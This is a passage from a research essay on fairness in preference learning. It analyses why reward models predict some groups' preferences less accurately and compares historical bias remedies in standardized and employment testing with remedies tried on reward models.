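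This doesn't give a flip rate, because participants had already made their choices and saw only one response on the second page. But it suggests that people remember little about such choices and that their explanations are weak evidence of what they prefer. Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. That result is more relevant to noise, although real differences between people contribute to the figure too.

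Random noise in the training data mainly shrinks a reward model's margins. Wu trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the pairs. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward margin fell much faster. For a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when 16% of the pairs were swapped, and for a model with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. Random swaps pull the predicted probability towards 50% but not past it. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins did far more damage, but that error is systematic because it reverses every label of one kind.

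### Opposed preferences

A model that gives each response a single reward can't fully satisfy two groups that disagree, even if each group is consistent. Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and the two groups prefer opposite responses on a fifth of pairs. On those pairs, users choose the majority's favourite four times as often as the alternative, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward margin of log 4, or about 1.4. The model then agrees with the majority on all pairs and with the minority on 80%, even without any noise in the data.

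A developer could close this gap by siding with the minority on half of the contested pairs. Agreement would then be 90% for both groups, but overall agreement would fall from 96% to 90%. The two groups' agreement rates can't add up to more than 180%, however the developer divides the contested pairs.

On the contested pairs, a model that fits the majority has 0% agreement with the minority. If the minority flipped 20% of its choices at random, agreement on those pairs would rise to 20%. Random flips only move agreement towards 50%, so they can't produce a rate below 50% by themselves.

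*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a dataset with common and rare preference styles. A standard reward model agreed with the majority styles 78.8% of the time and with the minority styles only 31.5% of the time. The researchers then trained separate models for each group and used them to train a single model that also received information about the user. That model agreed with the minority styles 74.5% of the time and with the majority styles 78.7% of the time, almost the same as before. The minority's choices were quite predictable, so noise can't explain the original result. However, these groups are defined by preference style, so the result doesn't show that demographic groups disagree as sharply.

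Jha's data from real people include comparisons where the experts agreed among themselves and so did the crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, so a model that matched the crowdworkers on all of them would match the experts on at most 90.8%.

With three groups, the conflict can be circular. Suppose three groups of equal size rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To reproduce these shares, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by log 2 (0.69), which is impossible. If the model ranks the responses in the order ABC, it agrees with one group on all three pairs and with each of the other groups on only one.

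*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with the same shares to separate two kinds of loss. The first can arise when a reward model represents responses too coarsely. For example, if its representation doesn't distinguish a curt refusal from a friendly one, both get the same reward. The second arises when the reward doesn't fit people's preferences between responses that the representation does distinguish, and cycles put a minimum on this loss.

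The two losses provably add up to the model's total excess loss. More detailed representations reduce the loss from coarseness, but they can also expose more conflicts that no single score can resolve. In experiments that included three real preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Overfitting may explain part of that result, since a model can ignore extra detail. Even so, developers can't rely on a larger model to close a gap that comes from opposed preferences.

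### Too little data from the group

A group can also be too small for the model to learn its preferences, even if no other group disagrees. For example, if only users in one country ask about that country's pension rules, no other users' choices conflict with theirs, but a few dozen preference pairs may not be enough for the model to learn which answers they prefer.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides a gap in error between two groups into differences in noise, bias and variance. Bias here is the error that remains after averaging over many possible training samples, and variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Collecting more data from a group usually reduces its variance. The paper also proves that if one group's labels are noisier, a model can have an average gap of zero only if it gets extra information or makes more errors than the best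 possible model.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) likewise attributes noise to data collection, and bias and variance to modelling choices that developers can improve. In preference data, noise can be reduced too, until the labels are fixed. Asking each person several times, or giving them longer to read, would reduce it.

A learning curve shows whether more data from a group would raise the model's agreement with it. Suppose agreement is 60% with 1,000 of the group's pairs in the training data, 63% with 2,000 and 64.5% with 4,000. If each doubling keeps adding half as much as the one before, agreement will level off at 66%. If the reference group's agreement is 70%, the remaining four-point gap probably has a cause other than too little data.

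A group's feedback can also change a model when no group's data is scarce. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses from a shared pool of 1,761 on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained copies of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

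Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. The researchers describe differences of this size as 3 to 5 percentage points.

Since every group supplied the same amount of data, these differences must come from whose ratings the models learned. They may partly reflect how people used the scale. Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, and a group that gives high ratings more freely may train a model to a lower standard. The study used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models and did not test whether each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings. It therefore shows that who rates matters, but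 not how large an agreement gap this causes.

People within each group also often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Alpha falls when people are careless or when they consistently disagree, so we can't tell from these figures which group's labels were noisier.

Even a large dataset may lack the comparisons that would reveal a group's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested four training methods on PRISM and found that they struggled to learn preferences between values, such as traditional and secular ones, because the responses being compared were too similar. If both responses to a question about marriage are secular, a religious user's choice between them doesn't show whether they would have preferred a religious one. An audit using the same pairs would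 also miss the problem, which would appear only when users saw more varied responses.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts preference training with tendencies its base model learned from a vast amount of text. The training changes those tendencies only where the human choices in the data conflict with them.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study then compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

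Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. For Llama-based models, 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 about agency. The original language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way.

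The researchers also built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The difference between the two narrowed with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mostly disappear. Models built from Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In two reward models from other developers, a large difference remained after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

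Christian and colleagues had no data on how well the models' scores matched different groups' preferences. If members of a group value close relationships more than individual success, a Llama-based reward model might predict their choices worse than a Gemma-based one would, but testing this would require data on their choices. Values inherited from the base model probably matter most for groups with little training data. If it takes 100,000 preference pairs to shift a general tendency, a few hundred pairs from one group are unlikely to correct a tendency that matters only to that group.

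### No information about who is asking

The best response to a prompt can depend on facts that the prompt doesn't mention. A vegetarian and a meat eater may both ask for a quick dinner recipe, but a reward model that sees only the prompt and the response must give a chicken recipe the same reward for both. Information about the user is then an omitted variable, like the high school in exam research. A model that had this information could give the same response different rewards for different users, so it could also resolve conflicts that a single score can't.

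Personal information doesn't automatically improve predictions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared two chatbot responses to each of their own queries, one written with access to notes about the user and one without. An LLM judge that received the same notes correctly predicted 59.6% of clear preferences, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. The judge and the reward models both favoured the personalised response far more often than users did. A model trained on participants' choices reached 72.8%.

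People's inconsistency limits how often a model can agree with their choices. If people repeat 73.9% of their clear choices, and every pair is equally noisy, a model that agrees with 72.8% of single choices matches about 83% of stable preferences, and one that agrees with 58.8% matches about 63%. The improvement doesn't show how much the personal notes helped, because the trained model also learned from choices on this task, and most of its features described the quality and form of the responses.

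Two studies of PRISM participants suggest that personal information adds little on average. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people differed consistently in how much they favored features such as length. But personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone's combined choices improved them by 1.11 points. The median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well.

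*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 of the participants back two years later to compare chatbots. These participants only slightly preferred a chatbot adapted to their own earlier ratings to one trained on everyone's ratings. The second chatbot may also have had some information about individual preferences, because people's prompts often reveal something about what they want.

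These averages are compatible with large effects in small groups. A gain of 13 points for 1% of users and no gain for anyone else would also average 0.13 points. To find such an effect, researchers would have to report the gain from personal information separately for each group.

### Tests that separate the causes

Having people repeat some of their choices gives an estimate of each group's ceiling, but this takes more data than the studies so far have collected. Distinguishing a group with a 90% ceiling from one with an 85% ceiling would take about 470 repeated pairs in each group, and more if a few people supply many of them. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend changing the wording and the order of the options. None of these checks will catch someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" and so answers a different question from other raters.

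When both groups judge the same pairs, differences in what they ask about can't explain a gap in how well the model predicts their preferences. If a gap remains, the auditor can look for pairs on which the groups prefer opposite responses.

Another test is to refit the reward model on choices from some members of the group and check its predictions for other members. As a control, the auditor should refit a second copy on the same number of choices from the reference group, since extra data from either group may help. If only the group's own data raise the model's agreement rate with the group, the original model missed something particular to the group. If neither refit helps, the choices may be too noisy or too few.

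The refitted model's agreement with the reference group shows whether the two groups' preferences conflict. If that agreement stays the same while agreement with the focal group rises, the original model was making avoidable errors. If it falls, the groups probably want different things. It can also fall because training on one group alone can make a model lose what it had learned, so the auditor should keep some of the reference group's data in the training data.

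This test can give misleading results if it uses only the pairs the model got wrong. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) refits reward models on the choices of PRISM participants from one country, keeping only the pairs where the original model disagreed with them. This focuses training on what is distinctive about the group, but it also selects for choices people made by mistake. If the original model matches 90% of the group's stable preferences and people mistakenly choose against those preferences 20% of the time, the model disagrees with 26% of the choices, and more than two-thirds of those choices are mistakes.

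The same problem affects a search for pair types with agreement below 50%. Auditors should define the types in advance, for example pairs in which only one response is a refusal, or find them in half of the data and test them on the other half. With 100 independent choices, chance is an unlikely explanation only if agreement is about 40% or lower. If agreement is below 50% in both groups, the model is wrong about that type of pair, but if it is below 50% in only one, the groups have opposed preferences.

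| Cause | Result that points to it | Error or limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier choices | The group's members repeat fewer of their choices | A limit set by the labels, whatever the model |
| Opposed preferences | On shared pairs, agreement is above 50% in one group and below 50% in the other | A limit of any single score |
| Too little data | Agreement rises with more of the group's data and doesn't fall elsewhere | An error by the model |
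| Inherited values | The gap changes with the base model when the preference data stay the same | An error by the model |
| Missing context | Agreement rises when the model receives information about the user | A limit of any score based only on the prompt and response |

If the prompt contains the relevant context and the reward model still predicts the wrong preference, the error is the model's. An example is favouring a chicken recipe after the user has mentioned being vegetarian. When two groups have opposed preferences, the total loss is unavoidable, but the developer still decides how to divide it. For example, the developer might choose between a model that correctly predicts 100% of one group's preferences and 80% of the other's, and a model that correctly predicts 90% for both.

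A gap can have several causes at once. Suppose a reference group and a focal group judge the same pairs, and the reward model agrees with the reference group 78% of the time and the focal group 66%. Repeated choices show that the reference group flips 10% of its choices and the focal group 15%. The formula for noise implies that the model matches 85% of the reference group's stable preferences. If it matched the same share of the focal group's, it would agree with that group 74.5% of the time, so the focal group's extra noise accounts for 3.5 points of the 12-point gap.

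Adding the focal group's data to the training set raises the model's agreement with that group to 69% before its agreement with the reference group starts to fall, so at least three points of the gap were model error. A separate model for the focal group reaches 72%, which suggests that another three points come from using one score for both groups. The last 2.5 points could come from missing context, or the separate model may still have too little data.

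## Which remedies worked in testing?

The remedies that lasted in testing, such as screening the questions and combining exams with other measures, left much of the score gap between groups. Within-group norming, which ranks applicants only against members of their own group, removed the gap, but the US Congress banned it in 1991. Most remedies aimed to reduce score differences rather than prediction errors, and reducing one can increase the other.

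### Screening questions

Test developers first ask reviewers to look for wording or content that could unfairly disadvantage some test takers, a step called sensitivity review. *Test Fairness*, by Smarter Balanced, which provides school tests to US states, describes the aim as removing unnecessary barriers for students who differ in characteristics such as native language, disability, religion and region.

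Developers then check each question for differential item functioning (DIF). The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT, converts a question's Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio to a scale called MH D-DIF:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio).

A negative value means the question is harder for the focal group than for reference group members with the same total score. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the three classes ETS uses and the rules for each.

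| Class | Size of MH D-DIF, ignoring its sign | Use in a new test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from 0 | Developers choose these questions first |
| B | Everything between A and C | Developers use these when class A runs short, preferring smaller values |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1.0 | Developers use these only if the test's content requires it, with a written reason and a second reviewer's agreement |

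The cutoff of 1.0 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53, and the cutoff of 1.5 to 1.89. If 60% of the reference group answers a question correctly, about 50% of matched focal group members do so at the first cutoff and 44% at the second. The care home prompt had an odds ratio of 2, which gives a value of −1.63. With only 300 people, that value isn't significantly beyond 1.0, so ETS would put the prompt in class B.

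A class C question can still be fair. In Zieky's example, women find a question about breast cancer easier than equally knowledgeable men do. The question is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. If ETS finds a class C question after people have taken the test, reviewers who didn't work on that test decide, before anyone receives a score, whether to remove it.

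Screening can improve individual questions. In *Revising SAT-Verbal Items to Eliminate Differential Item Functioning*, Curley and Schmitt (1993) rewrote and retested 23 questions with extreme DIF, apparently with success. The DIF often came from a particular word rather than the reasoning the question was meant to test. But some flags are false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the testing company ACT, warns that when only about 5% of a test's questions are flagged, chance could account for many of the flags.

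Removing flagged questions has little effect on the gap in total scores. Suppose the reference group averages 10 more correct answers on a 60-question test, and three class C questions each lower the focal group's chance of a correct answer by 16 percentage points. Removing that disadvantage would give the average focal group member 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 more correct answers, about 5% of the gap. The real effect is often smaller, because matching people on total scores compares each question with the rest of the test. Some flagged questions therefore favour the focal group, and removing those widens the gap.

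A more aggressive approach is to remove the questions with the largest raw differences between groups, whether or not they show DIF. Bazian, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this on three datasets from cognitive tests in *Prospects for Reducing Group Mean Differences on Cognitive Tests via Item Selection*. The gaps shrank modestly, with larger reductions when more questions were removed, but the researchers concluded that this approach can't come close to eliminating them. Removing questions seemed to have little effect on how well the tests predicted performance.

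### The Golden Rule settlement

One legal settlement made it a rule to select questions by raw differences. In 1976, the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents sued ETS, which had written the exam, and the state's insurance department. The parties settled in November 1984. According to *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984), ETS paid no damages and admitted no guilt, and the agreement was to last seven years.

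The plaintiffs' lawyers and their statistical consultant describe the rule in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989). Within each topic, ETS had to prefer questions that met two conditions:

1. At least 40% of Black candidates, of White candidates and of all candidates answered correctly.
2. The shares of Black and White candidates who answered correctly differed by no more than 15 percentage points.

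ETS had to start with the questions that had the smallest differences, and could use others only when those ran out. A question failed only if it missed a limit by more than sampling error could explain. With 1,000 candidates, 100 of them Black, the effective limits were about 37% and 20 points.

A DIF check compares candidates with similar knowledge, while this rule compares whole groups. Suppose 75% of White candidates and 50% of Black candidates answer a question correctly, but Black and White candidates with the same total score do equally well on it. ETS would put the question in class A, while the settlement would make it one of the last to be used. Shapiro and his co-authors accepted this because they aimed to reduce any avoidable difference, whatever its cause. They also objected that DIF can't detect a disadvantage that is the same on every question.

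In Illinois, the rule slightly narrowed the gap between White and Black candidates. In 1985, before the new forms came into use, 83% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. Shapiro and colleagues found that, among candidates with similar education, Black candidates' pass rates rose significantly between 1985 and 1987, while White candidates' barely changed. On six older forms of the exam's general section, the average percentage of correct answers was 10.7 points higher for White candidates than for Black candidates. On three forms assembled under the settlement, the differences were 10.0, 9.9 and 6.8 points.

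ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, wrote in 1987 that the results so far didn't suggest a higher pass rate for Black candidates, but the full results for that year weren't yet available. The lawyers and consultant had an interest in showing that their settlement worked. Still, the figures for individual forms support a small improvement.

The settlement also did little harm to the Illinois exam. The average correlation between a question and the total score was 0.46 on the older forms and 0.45 on the new ones. Shapiro and colleagues complained that ETS had prioritized its usual standards for difficulty and quality over the settlement's rule, which may explain why both the benefit and the harm were small.

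Researchers who applied the rule more strictly to other exams found larger drawbacks. Linn and Drasgow (1987), in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, applied it to the SAT and concluded that it did not find biased questions effectively and could make the test less reliable and less valid. Tesh (1990), in *Conceptualizations of test bias and adverse impact*, reports that only 25 of 85 verbal questions met both conditions. Tesh also describes a simulation by Marco in which a similar rule lowered the reliability of the SAT's verbal section from 0.89 to 0.82 for Black students and from 0.90 to 0.85 for White students. The reliability of the mathematics section barely changed.

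In *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees* (1987), Hackett, Holland and colleagues at ETS also built sections of a graduate admissions test to make the score gap between Black and white test takers as small as possible. They managed this while keeping the same content and average difficulty, but reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.71 on one type of question and from 0.69 to 0.58 on another. Only 64 Black test takers received these versions, so the estimates for them are rough.

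Reliability falls because the rule tends to remove questions of medium difficulty, which are often the best at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose the reference group's odds of answering correctly are 2.5 times the focal group's on every question. If 95% of the reference group answers an easy question correctly, 88% of the focal group does, a difference of 7 points. If 60% of the reference group answers a harder question correctly, only 38% of the focal group does, a difference of 22 points. The rule would keep the easy question and reject the harder one, although the groups' relative odds are the same on both.

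Tesh tested whether the rule reduced predictive bias, using data from 1,807 pupils in Georgia. Tesh shortened their eighth-grade tests under two versions of the rule and used the scores to predict tenth-grade results. The score gap between Black and White pupils narrowed, but the tests became less accurate predictors, and in mathematics the difference in prediction between the two groups grew. The slope relating eighth-grade mathematics scores to tenth-grade results had been 7% flatter for Black pupils than for White pupils, and it was 13% flatter on both shortened versions.

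The idea spread for a few years. A settlement over teacher exams in Alabama set a stricter limit of 5 points, and legislators in five states proposed similar rules, though none had become law by 1990, according to Tesh. Professional associations opposed the approach, and Anrig called the settlement a mistake. In 1987, ETS began using DIF in its teacher exams and in insurance exams outside Illinois.

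### Adding and weighting predictors

Employers can also combine an exam with other measures that predict performance but show smaller group differences. *The relationship between cognitive-ability saturation and subgroup mean differences* (2017) found that measures that depend more on cognitive ability tend to show larger gaps between groups of job applicants. The correlation was 0.84 for the gap between Black and White applicants and 0.95 for the gap between Hispanic and White applicants.

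Adding a measure with no gap shrinks the total gap by less than half. Suppose the groups differ by one standard deviation on an exam and don't differ on a questionnaire about work habits, and the two measures are uncorrelated within each group. If an employer adds the two standardized scores, the average difference is still 1, but the standard deviation of the total is √2, or 1.41. The gap is therefore 1/1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations.

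Even a small gap between groups' average scores can have a large effect on hiring. US regulators generally treat a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. According to Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, which outlines a 1994 paper by Sackett and Wilk, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations is enough to fall below that threshold if an employer hires half of the majority group, and a gap of about 0.12 is enough if it hires only a tenth.

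Pareto weighting shows how much accuracy would be lost with each further reduction in the group gap. An analyst tries many sets of weights for the measures and calculates the accuracy and the gap for each. The analyst discards any set if another does at least as well on both goals and better on one. The remaining sets form a curve, and the employer chooses one of them.

The table applies this to the exam and the questionnaire, assuming that the exam correlates 0.3 with job performance and the questionnaire 0.2, that neither is biased when used with the other, and that the employer hires half of the reference group. Gaps are in standard deviations within each group. The last column shows by how much a line fitted to the reference group overpredicts the focal group's performance.

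| Weight on the exam | Correlation with performance | Gap in combined score | Focal group's hiring rate, relative to the reference group's | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 32% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 41% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 48% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 58% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 81% | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 0.30 |

Reducing the exam's weight from 100% to 60% improves accuracy and narrows the gap. Reducing it further to 50% narrows the gap by about 15% and lowers the correlation by only 2%. But meeting the four-fifths rule requires a weight of about 20%, which lowers the correlation by a quarter from its best value.

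In this example, the groups' job performance still differs by 0.3 standard deviations. As the employer gives less weight to the exam, the combined score reflects less of that difference, so overprediction rises. Reducing the score gap therefore creates differential prediction, which the best-predicting combination did not have.

In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) trace Pareto weighting in hiring to 2007 work by De Corte and colleagues. The 2023 paper describes the older practice of adding and reweighting predictors as effective, though perhaps less so than people commonly believe. Pareto weights depend on the sample used to find them, so an employer should check the chosen weights on new applicants.

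### Separate equations and score bands

The most direct way to correct differential prediction is to use a separate regression equation for each group. In the earlier exam example, predicted grades were 3.0 + 0.4X for the reference group and 2.8 + 0.4X for the focal group. If a college used each group's own equation, neither group's grades would be overpredicted or underpredicted on average.

But a member of the focal group would then need an exam mark half a standard deviation higher to get the same predicted grade. A single equation for all groups usually overpredicts Black and Hispanic students' grades, so separate equations would lower many of these students' predictions and reduce their chances of admission. Women's predictions would generally rise. Separate equations can remove predictive bias while widening the gap in admissions.

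Score bands treat small differences as ties. Two people's marks can differ because of random error alone, so an employer might ignore any difference smaller than

1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r)),

where SD is the standard deviation of the marks and r is the exam's reliability. With a reliability of 0.9, the band is 0.88 standard deviations wide. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with marks of 82 and 90 would count as tied.

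Banding, which treats marks within a range as equal, changes little by itself. Suppose an employer hires 10% of the reference group, and the focal group averages one standard deviation lower. Hiring the people with the highest marks would take 1.1% of the focal group. If the employer instead hired everyone more than 1.72 standard deviations above the reference group's average, then chose at random among people between 0.84 and 1.72, it would hire 1.4% of the focal group. Hiring every focal group member in that band would raise the rate to 3.3%, but that improvement comes from preferring one group.

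An employer who uses banding ignores real information. A person who scores 90 is still likely to be better than a person who scores 82, even if the difference could be due to chance.

### Within-group norming

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. It converted each person's raw score into a percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. *Civil Rights* (1991), a critical article in *Reason* magazine, gives an example of four applicants who each have a raw score of 300. The Black applicant receives a percentile score of 83, the Hispanic applicant 67, and the White and Asian applicants 45.

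The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989) explains that the service adopted this method to keep the test from harming minority applicants' job prospects. The Academies' committee found that without adjustment, the service would refer very few minority applicants. It recommended adjusting scores enough to offset the effect of prediction errors on these applicants.

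Such errors are common when a test is a weak predictor. For example, a test might correlate 0.3 with job performance, while the focal group averages 1.0 standard deviations lower on the test and 0.4 lower in performance. Among people who would perform equally well, members of the focal group then score 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88 standard deviations lower on average, so able members of that group are much more likely to be rejected than equally able people outside it. Offsetting this would require adding 0.88 standard deviations to the group's scores, nearly as much as the full 1.0 that within-group norming adds.

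Within-group norming reduces the performance of hires relatively little when the test is this weak a predictor. Suppose the focal group makes up a fifth of applicants, and an employer hires the top fifth overall. If the employer uses raw scores, about 4% of hires come from the focal group. Within-group norming raises that share to 20% and reduces the improvement in performance over random hiring by about 9%. With a stronger predictor, the reduction would be larger.

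However, the adjusted scores predict performance poorly. In this example, norming removes the score gap, which raises the overprediction of the focal group's performance from 0.1 standard deviations to the full 0.4. An employer who sees two applicants with a score of 60 can't tell that their raw scores differ. Reason objected that neither employers nor job seekers saw the raw scores.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, with almost no opposition. The Act forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This also rules out separate regression equations for hiring. Employers can still use banding because the same band applies to everyone, but systematically favouring one group within a band is legally risky.

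### Machine-scored assessments

Developers can change the data used to train software that scores video interviews or applications. In a study published as part of *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), Hickman and colleagues added extra copies of data from high-performing minority members to the training data. This oversampling removed the group differences in that data. The resulting models had slightly smaller gaps between groups in their predictions and were slightly less accurate.

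The effect is small partly because oversampling changes what the model learns but not what applicants say. Suppose longer answers predict better performance within every group, and one group tends to give shorter answers. A model trained on balanced data will still learn to score longer answers higher, so that group will still receive lower scores.

Rottman and colleagues, who work for the video interview company HireVue, tested two other methods on real job interviews. One repeatedly removes predictors that both widen the gap and make the model less accurate. The other, multipenalty optimization, adds a penalty for group differences to the quantity that the model minimises during training. In outline, the model minimises

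prediction error + λ × group difference,

where λ (lambda) sets how much the group difference matters. Both methods reduced gaps while maintaining accuracy, and multipenalty optimization worked better.

These methods remove some signals that only help the model guess an applicant's group. For example, if managers rate men lower, a model may learn to score applicants higher when they say "my husband", because most people who say that are women. Removing that phrase could reduce the gap without losing any information about how well someone works.

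But Zhang and colleagues proved that if a model already predicts performance as well as possible, making it meet a stricter limit on group differences almost always makes it a biased predictor, even if all its inputs are unbiased. Without the limit, the model predicts the average performance of people with the same answers, and it has to depart from that average to meet the limit.

This can hurt some of the minority applicants it is meant to help. The model can't use race directly, so training rewards it for inferring race from applicants' answers and giving higher scores to those who seem to belong to the minority. Minority applicants whose answers resemble the majority's then lose out. If the majority performs better on average, these may be some of the strongest minority applicants.

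The proof is compatible with Rottman and colleagues' results. In the table of weights, reducing the exam's weight from 60% to 50% barely changed the correlation with performance but created a small overprediction. A developer who checks only accuracy and the size of the gap could miss this overprediction.

### Better criteria and evidence for each use

None of these remedies can correct a biased criterion. Suppose supervisors rate a group's members 0.2 standard deviations below their real job performance. A test that overpredicts those ratings by 0.1 then underpredicts the group's real performance by 0.1, and a regression on the ratings can't reveal this.

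Employers can reduce the problem by training supervisors, defining what each rating means or using more than one rater. Averaging several ratings reduces random error, which makes group differences in prediction easier to detect, but it doesn't remove bias the raters share. Rottman and colleagues suggest adjusting the criterion statistically to reduce group differences before training a model. This is safe only if there is evidence that the differences come from the ratings. If they reflect real performance, the adjustment introduces a new error.

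The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American professional associations, ask test developers to state each intended interpretation and use of a score and to provide evidence for each one. For example, evidence that an exam predicts college grades doesn't justify using it to award scholarships or hire staff.

The Standards also make developers and users responsible for checking differential prediction when they have enough data and earlier evidence or theory suggests a problem. Shapiro and colleagues had criticised the 1985 edition for setting similar conditions, because a developer who never collects data on groups may never find a reason to investigate. The Illinois case supports their concern, since neither ETS nor the state had collected racial data on the exam's candidates until the settlement required it.

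### Which remedies lasted

Sensitivity review and differential item functioning (DIF) checks became routine because they find faults in questions at modest cost and apply the same test to everyone. Smarter Balanced still relies on fairness and sensitivity guidelines. Combining predictors also remained in use, since a second good measure can both improve accuracy and reduce the gap between groups. Pareto weighting and multipenalty optimization extend that approach, but neither can eliminate a large gap without losing accuracy.

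| Remedy | What limited or ended it |
|---|---|
| Removing questions by raw group differences | Technical: it removed useful questions and didn't reliably reduce predictive bias |
| Oversampling | Technical: it had only a small effect on the gap |
| Banding with random choice | Technical: it had only a small effect on the gap |
| Separate equations for each group | Law, in US hiring: they reduce predictive bias but treat applicants differently by group |
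| Within-group norming | Law and politics, in US hiring: it removed the gap in scores but made them less comparable as predictions |

The legal limits matter less where no one is competing for a job, but a rule that lowers reliability or causes overprediction will do so under any law.

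## Do those remedies work for reward models and judges?

Some of the remedies work, but the best results are for groups that researchers defined by taste. Methods similar to the testing remedies have made reward models much better at predicting unusual preferences, provided the model has information about each user. For demographic groups, the remedy in the main test cut the average agreement gap by more than 40% but also made the reward models less accurate.

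| Remedy in testing | Closest counterpart | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity review | Sorting prompts by whether the user's group should affect the answer | Effect on a chatbot's responses, rated by LLM judges |
| Removing questions | Dropping comparisons on which raters disagree | Overall quality, not results by group |
| Penalising group differences in training | Pulling rewards or agreement rates together | Agreement gaps between demographic groups |
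| Oversampling | Extra weight on a small group's choices | Agreement with users who have rare tastes |
| Adding predictors | Telling the model about the user | Agreement with rare tastes and with individuals |
| Separate equations | A separate reward model for each group | Agreement with rare and common tastes |
| Better criteria | Weighting raters by reliability, or correcting a judge with a small human sample | Overall quality, not results by group |

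### Pulling rewards together

Li and colleagues followed their audit of PRISM with a remedy called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It builds on their test of answers imitating different groups, where those written as a non-religious person had a mean reward of −6.3 and those written as a Muslim −7.1. FaRM takes pairs of such answers with clearly different rewards and trains the reward model to score them alike. It minimises

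(1 − λ) × average of (r₁ − r₂)² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two groups' answers, θ is the reward model's parameters, and θ₀ is their original values. The second term penalises moving the parameters away from θ₀, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The model could reach a perfect score by giving every response the same reward if λ were 0, and it would not change at all if λ were 1.

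The table shows the results for two reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama. The agreement gap is the average of the max–min gaps for the nine attributes in PRISM, so 0.059 means 5.9 percentage points. The last four rows are scores out of 100 on standard tests of reward models.

| Measure | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
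| Mean squared reward difference | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Chat Hard | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The remaining gaps are about as large as those expected from sampling error alone, which average 3 points over the same nine attributes in the PRISM audit. However, Li and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which favours lucky results.

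The fall in squared reward differences doesn't by itself show that FaRM changed how the model ranks responses. Multiplying every reward by 0.4 would reduce those differences by 84%, about as much as FaRM did, without changing the order of any two responses.

### Smaller gaps, worse predictions

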